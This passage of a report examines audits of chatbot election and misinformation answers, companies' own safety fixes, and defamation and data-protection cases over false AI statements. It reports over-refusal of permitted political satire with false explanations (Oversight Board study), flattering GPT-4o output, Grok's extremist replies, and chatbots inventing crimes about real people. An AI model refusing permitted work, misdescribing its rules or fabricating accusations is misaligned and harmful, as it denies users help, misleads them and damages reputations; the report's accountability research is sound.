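Those answers still left out a lot. ChatGPT gave an incomplete list of candidates in 88.9% of responses about races for governor. It mentioned the state's official election site in only 39.4% of all responses, compared with 55.6% for Google's written summaries. In CyberScoop's *AI is getting better at election facts*, Thania Sanchez of States United said that ChatGPT might name the Republican and the Democrat but omit third-party candidates, leaving voters to think that only two people were running. Such an omission would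 not lower an accuracy score, because each name given would be correct.

De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) ran a harder test a few months later. In *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, they asked six models about voting in ten states, including the three in States United's second round. In June 2026, 12% of the English answers were inaccurate or out of date, and another 16% were incomplete or unclear. Meta's model twice gave the wrong date for Election Day. In Spanish, 18% of the answers were inaccurate or out of date.

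The researchers deliberately chose states with recent rule changes, lawsuits or controversies, where models were more likely to fail. They also asked each model each question only once per language. Their result shows that States United's zero applies to a fairly easy set of questions, not that models got worse after February.

### Corrections that arrive through search

Auditors can sometimes improve an answer without the company's help. In February 2026, Full Fact began asking Gemini models, Grok and ChatGPT about false claims just before it published articles debunking them, and again afterwards. In five months, the charity recorded 39 major errors, 33 before its articles appeared and six after.

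Three models had said that a fake picture of a damaged window on a Ryanair plane was real. All three gave correct answers after the fact check came out. Grok and one Gemini model changed their answers about an AI-generated image of Earth, supposedly from the Artemis II space mission, using Full Fact's work. Two other Gemini models still called it real. Grok also dropped a false quotation attributed to New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, but then said he wasn't the mayor.

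When an assistant changes its answer and cites a fact check published after the first test, it is fairly clear that its search system found a better source. The company need not have done anything. But this corrects only one claim. The model is no better at recognising the next fake image, and it may repeat the old mistake if it answers without searching.

The fall from 33 errors to six exaggerates the effect. Full Fact doesn't say how many questions it repeated, or how many answers went from right to wrong. Some apparent corrections could also be luck, since a model that gets a question wrong half the time has an even chance of getting it right when asked again. In a separate project, Full Fact asks chatbots the same questions every day. Doing that before and after each fact check would show whether an answer had really changed.

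OpenAI and Google objected to the test. OpenAI said that using a programming interface did not reproduce the ordinary ChatGPT experience, and that links to social media posts were a poor substitute for the images and videos themselves. Google said the Gemini models were out of date and that its website consistently debunked the same claims when the company tried them. Google made those checks after Full Fact contacted it, so they don't show how the website would have answered before publication.

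Publicity about one fault doesn't necessarily prevent similar ones. In August 2025, Full Fact exposed false AI summaries in Google Lens, a tool for searching with images. The Independent later published more examples, including a summary that linked an almost certainly AI-generated video to a stabbing attack on a train near Huntingdon.

### Repeated audits and changing products

NewsGuard's monthly audits of ten chatbots show that a short series of results can be misleading. The audits measured how often the chatbots repeated a false claim in the news, debunked it or refused to answer, and counted both repetitions and refusals as failures. *August 2024 -- AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2024) reports a failure rate of 59% in July 2024 and 49% in August. The rate fell to 38% in the September edition, then rose to 46% in the October edition.

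| Audit | Repeated the false claim | Gave no answer | Debunked the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 18% | 31% | 51% |
| September 2024 | 18% | 20% | 62% |
| October 2024 | 25% | 22% | 54% |
| August 2025 | 35% | 0% | 65% |

By September, failures in NewsGuard's audits had fallen by about a third since the first one, but the October result suggested it was too early to claim improvement. MediaPost's *Generative AI Bots Continue Spewing False Narratives, Audit Finds* describes another repeated NewsGuard audit, which found false narratives at similar rates months after the first, despite greater public scrutiny.

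Over the following year, the companies' own product decisions probably affected answers more than the audits did. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reports that companies had made chatbots answer more questions and given them web access. Both changes made the chatbots more useful for some questions but also gave them more opportunities to repeat false claims. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that they repeated such claims nearly twice as often as a year earlier.

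The audits also put little pressure on any one company. For the first year, NewsGuard kept each chatbot's results anonymous "to encourage collaboration with the platforms". It named the chatbots in September 2025, when it published the August results, saying that the stakes had grown too high.

### What a stronger test would need

A study of facial analysis software offers better evidence that public audits can change AI products. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated an earlier test of software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. The first audit had named IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii, whose systems often misclassified darker-skinned women. By the second audit, their error rates for this group had fallen by 18 to 30 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit hadn't covered, had error rates of 31% and 23% for the same group.

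That contrast suggests being named made a difference. But the first round didn't include Amazon and Kairos, so they might also have been improving, from a worse starting point. The task was also much simpler than judging an assistant's answers, because the photographs were the same each time and there were only two possible labels.

Auditors could choose at random which of an assistant's faults to report. Suppose they find 200 questions that the assistant consistently gets wrong, send the company 100 and keep the other 100 secret. A month later, the assistant gets 30 of the reported questions wrong and 70 of the secret ones. A new model or better search would have affected both groups, so the gap of 40 is good evidence that reporting the questions made a difference.

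The improvement in answers to 30 of the secret questions is harder to interpret. The company might have fixed an underlying problem that also affected the reported questions, or it might have released a better model for unrelated reasons. In the best case, a thorough fix would improve both groups equally, and comparing them would wrongly suggest that the report had no effect. Auditors therefore still need a comparison company that they haven't told about their findings.

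The auditors should test the consumer app several times before sending the report, to measure any existing trend. They should include questions that the assistant already answers correctly. If it later gets these wrong or refuses to answer them, the repair has had side effects. Re-testing after a few months would show whether a later update had brought the faults back.

Keeping faults secret is risky when a wrong answer could stop someone voting or harm their health. Auditors could report the most dangerous faults at once, choose at random which of the rest to report, and then disclose everything after a few weeks. The company could help by giving the date and type of each change it made. Microsoft told AlgorithmWatch in 2023 that it had corrected some answers, but outsiders had to guess that one of the corrections was a block, based on a refusal in the wrong language.

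## What do companies check themselves, and does it work?

A company can see its assistant's conversations, instructions and software, which outsiders have to guess at, and it can change the assistant the same day it finds a problem. Some companies have used this access to find and reduce serious faults. But companies also choose what to measure and which results to publish, and some of the worst answers of 2025 came from rules and instructions that their own staff had written.

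### What each check can stop

Some developers publish rules for how their models should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution. Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, from September 2026, requires models to fail a task rather than break the rules, though Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training. Published rules give outsiders a standard to hold the company to, but they improve answers only if training and testing make the model follow them.

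In *Claude's Constitution Needs a Bill of Rights and Oversight*, Suzanne Nossel describes asking Claude about Anthropic's 80-page constitution a week after its release. Claude had no information about it until it searched. This is weak evidence that the rules had no effect, because training can change a model's behaviour without teaching it to describe the document used in training. A stronger objection, which Nossel raises and Tech Policy Press' *What AI Companies Can Learn From the Oversight Board* repeats, is that the constitution has no enforcement mechanism. Anthropic can also rewrite it. Commentary from the University of Oxford (2026) notes that the 2023 version referred to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and the new one does not.

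Tests before release catch only the faults that somebody thought to measure, and a bad result stops a release only if it reaches someone who is able and willing to block it. In 2024 OpenAI gave a committee of its board the authority to delay releases over safety concerns, but in 2025 the company still released a GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users.

Once an assistant is in use, the company can monitor conversations and step in. In September 2025 OpenAI began testing a router, software that chooses which model answers each message. OpenAI had announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* that it would send conversations showing acute distress to a reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering and follows safety rules more consistently. By October, according to OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025), many of these messages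 went to GPT-5 Instant instead, so that users got help faster. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said the switch is temporary and happens message by message (quoted in Willison, 2025). A router can limit harm without retraining the user's chosen model, but only in conversations where it detects distress.

Expert councils can point out harms that engineers overlook. Aaronson and Moreno (2026) recount in *Do Chatbot Developers Act Responsibly toward their Users?* that OpenAI set up an eight-person council on users' well-being after an inquiry by the US Federal Trade Commission. The council only gives advice, which the company can ignore.

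Staff can raise concerns too, and they often know the most, but they depend on the company for their jobs. In a critique from Georgetown Law (2025), three former federal consumer protection officials urge companies to tell employees how to take safety concerns to regulators without retaliation. The officials also note that Steven Adler, who once led product safety at OpenAI, has questioned the company's transparency since leaving.

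### ChatGPT and users in distress

OpenAI's work on conversations with people in distress is the best-documented attempt by a company to find a fault, fix it and measure the result. In September 2025, shortly after the family of a teenager who had died by suicide sued OpenAI, THE Journal's *OpenAI to Enhance ChatGPT Safety Features* (2025) reported that the company had admitted its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model on 3 October. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that answers falling short of the company's rules were 65% to 80% less common after the update than with the 15 August version.

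OpenAI wrote detailed guides to what good and bad answers look like in conversations about psychosis or mania, suicide or self-harm, and emotional reliance on the chatbot. It then trained the model with these guides. To measure the result, it estimated how often answers in real conversations broke the guides, ran automated tests on difficult conversations, and had psychiatrists and psychologists rate more than 1,800 answers.

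| Subject | Fall in bad answers in real use, compared with August's GPT-5 | Fall in bad answers according to clinicians, compared with GPT-4o | Good answers in automated tests, August and October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis and mania | 65% | 39% | 27%, then 92% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 52% | 77%, then 91% |
| Emotional reliance | About 80% | 42% | 50%, then 97% |

All three methods point the same way, so the answers probably did improve. How much they improved is far less certain.

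The clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o, not with August's GPT-5, so their ratings support the general claim of improvement but don't test the headline figure of 65% to 80%. The clinicians came from a network OpenAI assembled. More than 170 of its members helped with the project in one or more ways, including writing ideal answers and rating the model's answers, so some may have rated a model that had learned from their own examples. They agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time. If about half the answers were bad, that gives a Cohen's kappa of roughly 0.42 to 0.54, which indicates moderate agreement.

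The automated tests probably exaggerate the improvement. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that the company built them around cases its existing models handled badly, which favours any newer model. Failures fell by 90% and 95% on the mental health and emotional reliance tests that OpenAI created for this update, but by 47% and 44% on its two existing self-harm tests. OpenAI had already done more work on self-harm, which may explain part of the gap.

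Language models graded the tests in the addendum. OpenAI also used the same guides to train the model and track its performance. If a guide is wrong about what helps a person with delusions, the model will learn the mistake and score well for it.

The estimates from real use are the most relevant, but they depend on finding very rare conversations. OpenAI estimates that about one message in 10,000 shows possible signs of psychosis or mania. If a detector caught 90% of those messages and wrongly flagged 0.1% of the others, then in a million messages it would find 90 of the 100 real cases and raise about 1,000 false alarms. Only about one flagged message in 12 would be real. A small change to the detector could therefore change the reported failure rate even if the assistant's answers stayed the same. OpenAI acknowledges this difficulty and says its estimates may change materially. It also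 doesn't give the starting rate in real use, so the absolute size of the fall is unknown.

Even rare kinds of conversation can involve many people. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. At the 500 million weekly users ChatGPT had in April 2025, that would be 750,000 people a week.

Some results got worse after the update. On SimpleQA, a set of about 4,000 short factual questions, the share of correct answers fell from 46% to 44% and the hallucination rate rose from 49% to 52%. These changes are small and the questions are deliberately difficult, but OpenAI deserves credit for publishing results that a report covering only distress would have left out.

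Nobody outside OpenAI checked the headline figure. Critics at Georgetown Law objected that the company had chosen its own categories, leaving out substance abuse, for example, and had not committed to regular updates. They also thought it unclear how independent the clinicians were, or what happened when their advice conflicted with profit. OpenAI warned that later measurements might not be comparable with these.

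### What the 2026 figures add

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) describes a change meant to catch danger that builds up gradually. A request that looks harmless alone may look different after an earlier conversation about wanting to hurt someone. A separate model now writes short notes, which OpenAI calls safety summaries, about such warning signs. ChatGPT can use them for a limited time in later conversations when there is a serious safety concern.

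In OpenAI's tests of long conversations, safe responses improved by 50% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 16% in cases of harm to others. In tests across several conversations with GPT-5.5 Instant, then the default model, safe responses improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. OpenAI did not report starting rates or results from real use.

The October figures measured the fall in bad answers, while these measure the rise in good ones. The same change can look very different depending on which is reported. In October's automated self-harm test, for example, good answers rose from 77% to 91%, which is an 18% increase in good answers but a 61% reduction in bad ones.

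In October, OpenAI had also said that its latest models were more than 95% reliable in long, difficult conversations. The 50% improvement in the May test is possible only if the starting rate was 67% or lower, so that test was presumably harder. Making tests harder is a sensible way to keep finding faults, but it leaves outsiders with no continuous record of whether ChatGPT is getting safer.

Safety summaries can introduce errors. Graders gave them an average of 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but 4.34 for factual accuracy. A false note about a user's past could make ChatGPT too cautious with them later, and they might never learn why. OpenAI found that users had no meaningful preference between ordinary answers written with and without the summaries, which suggests that any such effect on everyday conversations is small.

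### Failures at xAI and Meta

Grok's failures in 2025 show how quickly an internal change can spoil an assistant's answers. On 14 May, Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts on X. Its developer, xAI, said that someone had bypassed its review process and made an unauthorised change to the system prompt, directing Grok to give a particular response on a political topic. xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts, prevent employees from changing them without review, and set up a team to monitor answers around the clock.

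Less than eight weeks later, on 8 July, Grok praised Hitler and posted antisemitic replies. xAI apologised and blamed an update to the software around the model, not the model itself. It said outdated code had given Grok instructions that made it echo users' posts, including extremist ones. The update was live for 16 hours. xAI said it had removed the code and reorganised the system, and would publish the new prompt.

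The May remedies targeted an employee who evaded review, but in July the harmful instructions arrived in a software update, which a stricter review of prompts might not have covered. Testing the finished bot on a sample of hostile posts before the update went live would have been more likely to expose the fault, whatever its source. Monitoring may have shortened the episode, but it still lasted 16 hours, a long time for an assistant that replies in public.

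At Meta, the approved rules themselves were at fault. In August 2025, Reuters disclosed an internal document of more than 200 pages that told staff and contractors which chatbot behaviour to treat as acceptable. It allowed "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. It also let chatbots make false statements about real people if they acknowledged that the statements were untrue. Reuters reported that Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the document. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine, called the passages about children erroneous, and said it had removed them after Reuters asked about them.

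Meta's rules for its chatbots allowed answers that most parents would find appalling, so a test against those rules would have passed them. More reviewers did not help, because several departments had already approved the rules. Meta corrected the rules after a journalist obtained them, which is a good argument for publishing them. Deleting the passages was only a first step, because a model trained under the old rules could keep giving such answers until Meta retrained it or added a filter.

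### Announced changes and completed ones

Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, looked for patterns in how organisations respond to failures like these. They collected 9,705 entries, each represented by one news article, from three public databases of AI incidents. They used a language model to pick out the reported responses, and classified 6,893 of the entries using a scheme with 32 subcategories.

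An existing MIT scheme covered ways to reduce risk, such as testing and oversight. The researchers added categories for corrections and restrictions, legal action, financial measures, and avoidance or denial. Between 77% and 81% of the classified entries, depending on the database, contained at least one of these added responses. The researchers treat denial as harmful in itself because it can delay the information that regulators and courts need to act.

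These counts don't show how often companies fix problems. A reported response may be only a promise, and Popchanovska and colleagues did not check whether organisations kept their promises or whether the measures worked. The counts also rely on news articles, so a company that quietly repaired a fault could appear to have done nothing.

| Case | What the company said | What outsiders could check |
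|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT and distress, October 2025 | It had updated the model and reduced bad answers by 65% to 80% | The new model's answers, but not the reduction in real use |
| Grok, May 2025 | It would publish prompts, tighten review and monitor answers constantly | The published prompts, but not the review or the monitoring |
| Grok, July 2025 | It had removed outdated code | Grok's later public replies, but not the code |
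| Meta's guidelines, August 2025 | It had deleted the passages about children | The chatbots' later answers, but not the internal document |

Even when outsiders can check answers from after the change, they rarely have matching answers from before it. The same gap made many audits hard to interpret.

Aaronson and Moreno searched the websites of OpenAI, Google, xAI and DeepSeek in December 2025 and found that none named the person or group, at staff, management or board level, who was accountable for responsible AI. Each company may well have assigned the job internally, but a user with a serious complaint or a legislator who wanted an explanation could not find out from the website who was supposed to respond.

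The researchers also read the companies' technical documents and asked an older and a newer model from each company the same five questions about users' rights and welfare. The older models tended to describe users' welfare as an ethical duty of AI systems. The newer ones placed the responsibility on the people who build and deploy those systems, although the models' developers named nobody as responsible.

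The chatbots' answers often went into more detail than the companies' documents. Grok 4 described a crisis protocol that it followed "every single time", but the researchers found no self-harm policy on xAI's website. GPT-4o said that OpenAI trained on conversations only if users opted in, while GPT-5 said the company might train on them unless users opted out. Aaronson and Moreno acknowledge that chatbots can't reliably report on their own systems, so somebody still has to check an assistant's description of its safeguards.

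### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta has gone further than most companies in handing some decisions to people it does not manage. Its Oversight Board, a body of 20 experts, decides whether particular posts should stay on Facebook, Instagram and Threads, and Meta treats those decisions as binding. The Board also makes policy recommendations, which Meta has to answer but can reject.

Several arrangements protect Meta's Oversight Board from pressure. Meta cannot fire the Board's members, and the Board's money passes through a trust that Meta does not control. *Meta's oversight board rebukes company over policy overhaul* (Paul and Wang, 2025) reports that Meta committed $130 million when it launched the Board and another $150 million in 2022. The trust protects money already paid, but the Board still needs Meta to keep contributing.

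The legal article *The Meta Oversight Board and the Empty Promise of Legitimacy* argues that the Board's rulings look like a court's but technically bind no one, since Meta created the Board voluntarily and it exists at Meta's whim. This describes the law fairly, but the Board has still changed what Meta does. It recommended telling users when Meta removed their posts because of a government request, and Meta did so in 2024 and published evidence that users received the notices. Turner (2026), in *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*, says that Meta had responded to 326 recommendations by December 2025. A response can be a refusal, so that number alone doesn't measure the Board's influence.

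In 2026 the Oversight Board extended its work to AI. Its paper *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) describes a test of ten models from six companies, including Meta. In March, researchers asked each model to write protest flyers and satirical limericks about leaders and institutions in ten places. Five of the places, including China, Saudi Arabia and Thailand, actively enforce laws against criticising the authorities. The other five, including Britain, Japan and the United States, have no such laws or rarely enforce them. The researchers sent every request five times, in English, from Australia.

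The models refused 14% of requests about the permissive places and 34% of those about the restrictive ones. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick refused none of the first group and 30% of the second. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 16% and 59%. Someone in Brisbane could therefore get less help with a flyer against the Saudi government than with one against the British government, although Australian law allows both.

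The models' explanations were often wrong. Claude Sonnet 4 refused to write a flyer against Turkey's president, saying that it did not target any political leader, "regardless of country". But it wrote all five flyers requested against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles. A user who saw only the refusal would have had no reason to doubt the explanation.

The overall pattern is more reliable than the results for individual models. The Board writes that Gemini 3 Flash never refused to write a flyer or limerick, but one of its tables gives the model a 25% refusal rate for Taiwan. The Board tested models through programming interfaces with the cloud providers' extra filters switched off, so its figures don't measure what users of the companies' apps would have seen. It could not determine whether the refusals came from training data, safety training or deliberate restrictions.

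The Board tested Meta's model the same way as the others and published an unflattering result, which is some evidence of independence. It had much less power to get anything changed, because its binding decisions concern posts and no company other than Meta has to answer its advice. It urged AI companies to disclose government requests that affect their models, publish policies for handling them, and tell users when a legal restriction has influenced an answer. *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech* (Tang, 2026) reports that the Associated Press asked several of the companies for a response and received no immediate reply. No re-test appears to have followed, and no company has publicly linked a change in its assistant to the report.

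Whether the Board gains more power over assistants depends partly on Meta. In *What We're Working on Next*, Carozza (2026) says the Board wants to press for safeguards in the design of language models and to work with more companies, while keeping Meta as its core responsibility. GigaLaw, summarising an Engadget report in *Meta's Oversight Board Considering Changes Based on AI*, says Meta has so far declined to let the Board work for other companies.

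The Board's members want AI companies to set up similar bodies. Writing in Tech Policy Press, they call for irrevocable funding, fixed terms, published reasoning and a duty on the company to respond. They have an interest in promoting boards like their own, but these features would address weaknesses in an advisory council that the company can disband. The features would not solve the problem of scale. A ruling on one post can set a precedent for similar posts, but an assistant writes a new answer each time, so a ruling on one answer does little unless engineers turn it into a test or a change in training.

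### Whether insiders can judge their own case

Relying on insiders makes the most sense when the evidence is private and the danger is immediate. Only OpenAI could estimate how many ChatGPT users showed signs of suicidal intent and redirect their messages to another model within weeks of announcing the plan. An outside auditor would need access to some of the most sensitive conversations people have, which would create a privacy problem. Outsiders could see that Grok's replies had gone wrong, but they couldn't switch off the code responsible at xAI.

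Speed and access don't make the company a fair judge of the result, though. A safer answer may end a conversation that would otherwise have kept someone using the product, and the people weighing safety against profit work for the company that makes the profit. For this reason, critics at Georgetown Law doubt that companies will adopt strong measures voluntarily. They want companies to name the executives responsible and record who authorised each release. They also want independent audits that government agencies conduct or can at least review. Aaronson and Moreno likewise recommend a named person to handle users' concerns and a yearly independent evaluation.

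Companies could continue to fix faults themselves but let outsiders measure whether the fixes work. For conversations about distress, outside clinicians could write the test conversations and marking rules, and keep both secret until the company had finished its update. The company would then run the old and new models on the test conversations, and clinicians it had not chosen would rate the answers without knowing which model wrote each one. Those clinicians would publish the result even if it reflected badly on the company. Outsiders would not need to read users' real conversations.

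Such a test would still miss problems that appear only in real use, and a yearly evaluation would be too infrequent for a product that changes every few weeks. The company would need to keep testing and monitoring the product itself between evaluations, but the outside results would show whether its own figures could be trusted.

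## Can a person get a false statement about them corrected?

A person can sometimes get an assistant to stop giving a particular false answer about them, but nobody can guarantee that the statement won't return. They can ask the company to correct it, complain to a data protection authority or sue for defamation. In each case they have to start a claim, find the right forum, gather evidence and wait for a decision, and claimants have had trouble at every step.

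### Why a false statement is hard to remove

A newspaper can correct an article because the article sits in one place, but an assistant's false answer may not exist until someone asks the question. The model contains no separate file on each person that the company could correct. Deleting documents about the person may not help either, because a model can make errors that appear nowhere in its training text.

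In 2024 OpenAI faced a complaint about a wrong date of birth. According to CPO Magazine, the company says it can't list what the model holds about a person, say where the information came from, or go into the training data to correct an answer. In its privacy policy, OpenAI lets people request corrections but warns that technical difficulties may prevent it from making them.

A company can still make a false statement less likely to appear, usually by filtering a name, changing a source or training the model further.

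| Remedy | What it removes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Filter on the name | Answers to questions that use the name, including true answers | The model's tendency to make the claim, for example when someone describes the person without naming them |
| Changed source | Errors that the assistant copied from that source | Errors that the model makes without searching, or by combining pages wrongly |
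| Further training | Some of the false answers, across many wordings of the question | A chance that the claim returns in other words or after a later update |

A filter on a name can also block answers about other people who share it. Correcting a source works best when the assistant copied a mistake from a web page. If the assistant merged accurate reports about two different people, there is no false page to correct.

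The person can't easily check whether a correction worked. Suppose an assistant still makes the false claim in one of every 50 conversations. Someone who asks ten times has about an 82% chance of never seeing it, and would need to ask about 150 times to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

### Starting a claim

Someone has to discover a false statement before it can be corrected. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian man, discovered one by asking ChatGPT who he was, according to BBC's *Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children*. ChatGPT replied that he had murdered two of his sons and tried to kill a third. Law Society of Ireland's *ChatGPT faces lawsuit over false murder claim* notes that the invented story correctly gave the number and sex of his children and his home town, which would have made it more convincing to anyone who knew him slightly. If a neighbour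 or employer had asked instead, Holmen might never have found out.

The complaint then has to reach somebody who can act on it. In January 2026, two Munich publishing companies found that Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above its search results, connected them with scams. According to the regional court that heard their case (LG München I, 2026), their lawyers sent Google a letter and an email on 2 February. Google replied the same day that it couldn't process complaints sent to that email address, and directed them to an online form. They submitted the form, but they told the court that a search on 10 February still produced a similar summary. On 24 February, Google asked them for more information.

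Personal attention from the company may not help either. In December 2023 Robby Starbuck, an American conservative activist, posted on X that Google's Bard chatbot was spreading falsehoods about him, and tagged the company and its chief executive. According to his account, summarised in Delaware Superior Court's *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026), a Google employee contacted him that day and exchanged emails with him, but wrote in February 2024 that she had tried to help without success and had resigned. The court accepted this account only to decide whether his case could continue.

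### Finding the right forum

European data protection law seems well suited to these complaints because it makes accuracy a legal duty. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people can have false personal data corrected or deleted. They can also ask what data a company holds about them and where it came from, according to Infosecurity Magazine. These rights work well for a customer database, but it is less clear how a company should correct a sentence that its model generates on request.

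noyb, a privacy group based in Vienna, has brought two complaints against OpenAI that raise this problem. It filed the first in April 2024 for an unnamed public figure, whom Fortune (2024) identified as the group's founder, Max Schrems. ChatGPT had given the wrong date of birth for him. OpenAI said that it could not correct the date, only filter or block questions about him. Silicon Republic's *OpenAI faces fresh EU troubles over ChatGPT’s ‘hallucinations’* reports that noyb wanted the Austrian authority to investigate how OpenAI ensures accuracy, and to make the company comply with Schrems's request to see his data.

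Settling who should handle the complaint took almost nine months. According to the log in noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, the Austrian authority first tried to arrange a settlement. In June 2024 OpenAI sent Schrems a reply to his data request, which noyb thought incomplete. In September the authority decided the case was not Austria's alone, because OpenAI has its main European base in Ireland. The Irish regulator passed the complaint to a complaint-handling unit in January 2025, and noyb still listed it as pending in December 2025.

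The second complaint, filed in Norway in March 2025, concerns Holmen. noyb's *Complaint* (2025) objects to the processing of personal data that leads to inaccurate outputs, so the argument doesn't depend on finding the false story stored in the model. The group asked the Norwegian authority to order OpenAI to delete the defamatory output and fine-tune the model to eliminate inaccurate results. OpenAI could delete the answer from Holmen's chat history, but that would not affect what ChatGPT told the next person. Fine-tuning might change later answers, although OpenAI could not prove that it had eliminated every false one. This case also moved to Ireland, and noyb still listed it as pending in November 2026, 20 months after filing it.

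Companies can't use the GDPR this way. The Munich court held that it did not apply to the two publishers because it protects only individuals. The publishers relied instead on German law protecting a company's reputation.

In the United States, claimants usually sue for defamation, and the parties may first dispute which court should hear the case. Wolf River Electric, a solar company, sued Google in Minnesota over an AI Overview that said the state's attorney general was suing the company. Wolf River claims it lost $24.7 million in 2024 as a result. Wolf River Electric's *Summons* (2025) gave Google 21 days to respond. Google tried to move the case to federal court, which large companies generally prefer. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a law blog, reports that a federal judge ruled in January 2026 that Google had asked too late. That was nearly ten months after Wolf River served its complaint,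 and only the choice of court had been decided. There appears to have been no ruling since.

### Whether US immunity covers generated text

Section 230, a US law from 1996, bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. It is the main reason Americans can rarely sue a social network over another user's post. If it also covered AI-generated answers, most defamation claims over those answers would fail before anyone examined the evidence.

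The law professors Volokh and Bambauer argue that Section 230 does not protect AI-generated content. When a chatbot invents a criminal record, no other person has provided the information. The company has a better argument when its assistant accurately repeats a false statement from a web page, because someone else wrote it. Many answers fall between these two cases, because the assistant takes facts from several pages and connects them in its own words.

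The Delaware court did not settle the question of immunity in Starbuck's case, because Google's motion to dismiss challenged only publication, fault and damages. For the purposes of that motion, Google accepted that an AI answer can be defamatory.

A Munich court rejected a similar argument from Google under German law, which gives search engines some protection when they merely list other people's content. According to PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich*, the judges gave most weight to the fact that none of the linked pages connected the publishers with the disreputable companies. The overview itself made that connection. This reasoning would be harder to apply to a summary that accurately repeated a false claim from its source.

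### Gathering evidence

In the United States, a person suing an AI company for defamation generally has to show that a false statement about them reached someone else, that the company was at fault, and that the statement caused harm. The best-known person to lose such a case is Mark Walters, a radio host. A journalist named Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving a gun rights foundation, and it falsely said that Walters was accused of embezzling the foundation's money.

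In May 2025 a Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI on three separate grounds (Loeb & Loeb, *Walters v. OpenAI LLC*, 2025): a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the answer as fact, Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault, and he could not recover damages. Goldman, in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, points out that Walters had admitted suffering no actual harm, and thinks he should have dropped the case then. The ruling is therefore a poor guide to what would happen to someone who had lost a job or a contract.

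In defamation law, a statement is published once it reaches one person other than the claimant. This is much harder to prove for a private chat than for a newspaper. Holmen's own conversation would not count, although a data protection complaint doesn't require him to show that anyone else saw the answer. Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age* notes that OpenAI argued early in the Walters case that ChatGPT's output isn't publication at all. The judge let the case continue without explaining why, and the final ruling rested on other grounds.

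Starbuck says that two people approached him about things Google's AI had told them, but he has not named them. He also says that the AI's own output stated that it had given false statements about him to 2,843,917 users. Google replied that he was asking the court to trust a chatbot that he accused of constantly lying. That objection is strong because a chatbot's output is not reliable evidence about its own system. But at this stage the Delaware court asks only whether he could possibly succeed, and the judge found it possible that the figure was right. Google's own records would be much better evidence, and Starbuck can now seek them through discovery, when each side must hand over relevant material.

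OpenAI's warnings helped it win against Walters, but Riehl also knew from experience that ChatGPT made things up, and he established within 90 minutes that this accusation was false. Walters had argued that OpenAI was like a neighbourhood gossip who admits that a story may not be true and tells it anyway (quoted in Law360, *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit*, 2025). Goldman observes that if such warnings are enough to prevent liability, there is little point in bringing this kind of case.

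Other courts have been less receptive to disclaimers. In Illinois, James Keene, an author and former FBI operative, sued Google after an AI Overview said he was serving a life sentence for murdering three women. Mealey's *Google* (2026) describes Google's argument that its disclaimers would stop ordinary users from taking AI Overviews as fact. The judge found that the parties disputed whether a disclaimer had appeared, and let part of the case proceed in September 2026. In Delaware, the judge refused to consider Google's warnings without evidence of what users had seen, and noted that Delaware law doesn't require a claimant to prove that the reader believed the statement.

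The Munich court went furthest, rejecting the argument that users could check the links and knew not to trust AI blindly (Connor, 2026, *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers*). A general warning appears with true answers as well as false ones, so readers can't use it to tell which answers are false.

Private individuals generally have to prove at least negligence, meaning a lack of reasonable care. Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent to release a product it knew would make things up. The judge answered that this argument would make OpenAI liable for every mistake, however careful it had been. Walters needed evidence of what a careful company would have done differently, and he offered none. He also didn't challenge OpenAI's expert, who called the company's efforts to prevent errors industry-leading. Goldman sees a problem with judging OpenAI by the industry's standard,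 since a company that large more or less sets that standard.

Public figures have to prove "actual malice", which means that the people responsible for the statement, not the company in general, knew it was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Since no employee reads an answer before the user does, the best evidence is often an earlier complaint. Starbuck, who is suing Google over 22 statements, says he wrote to the company on 31 July and 12 August 2025, and all 22 came afterwards.

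A company warned about one falsehood doesn't necessarily know that its assistant will invent another. Starbuck's list of 22 statements includes false claims of sexual assault, a shooting and participation in the January 2021 attack on the US Capitol. The judge had not seen his letters, so she did not know which statements they identified, but she thought it possible that they covered all 22 and that the right people at Google had read them. She denied Google's motion on 24 July 2026. Starbuck still has to prove actual malice by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in most civil cases.

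### Whether the answers changed

| Claim | Latest known stage | Evidence about later answers |
|---|---|---|
| Schrems and OpenAI | Pending in December 2025 | OpenAI said it could block questions but not correct the date |
| Holmen and OpenAI | Pending in November 2026 | By March 2025, ChatGPT no longer told the murder story when asked about him |
| Walters and OpenAI | OpenAI won in May 2025 | The judgment required no change |
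| Wolf River and Google | In Minnesota's state court after a January 2026 ruling | The false claim still appeared in November 2025, after Google said it had fixed it |
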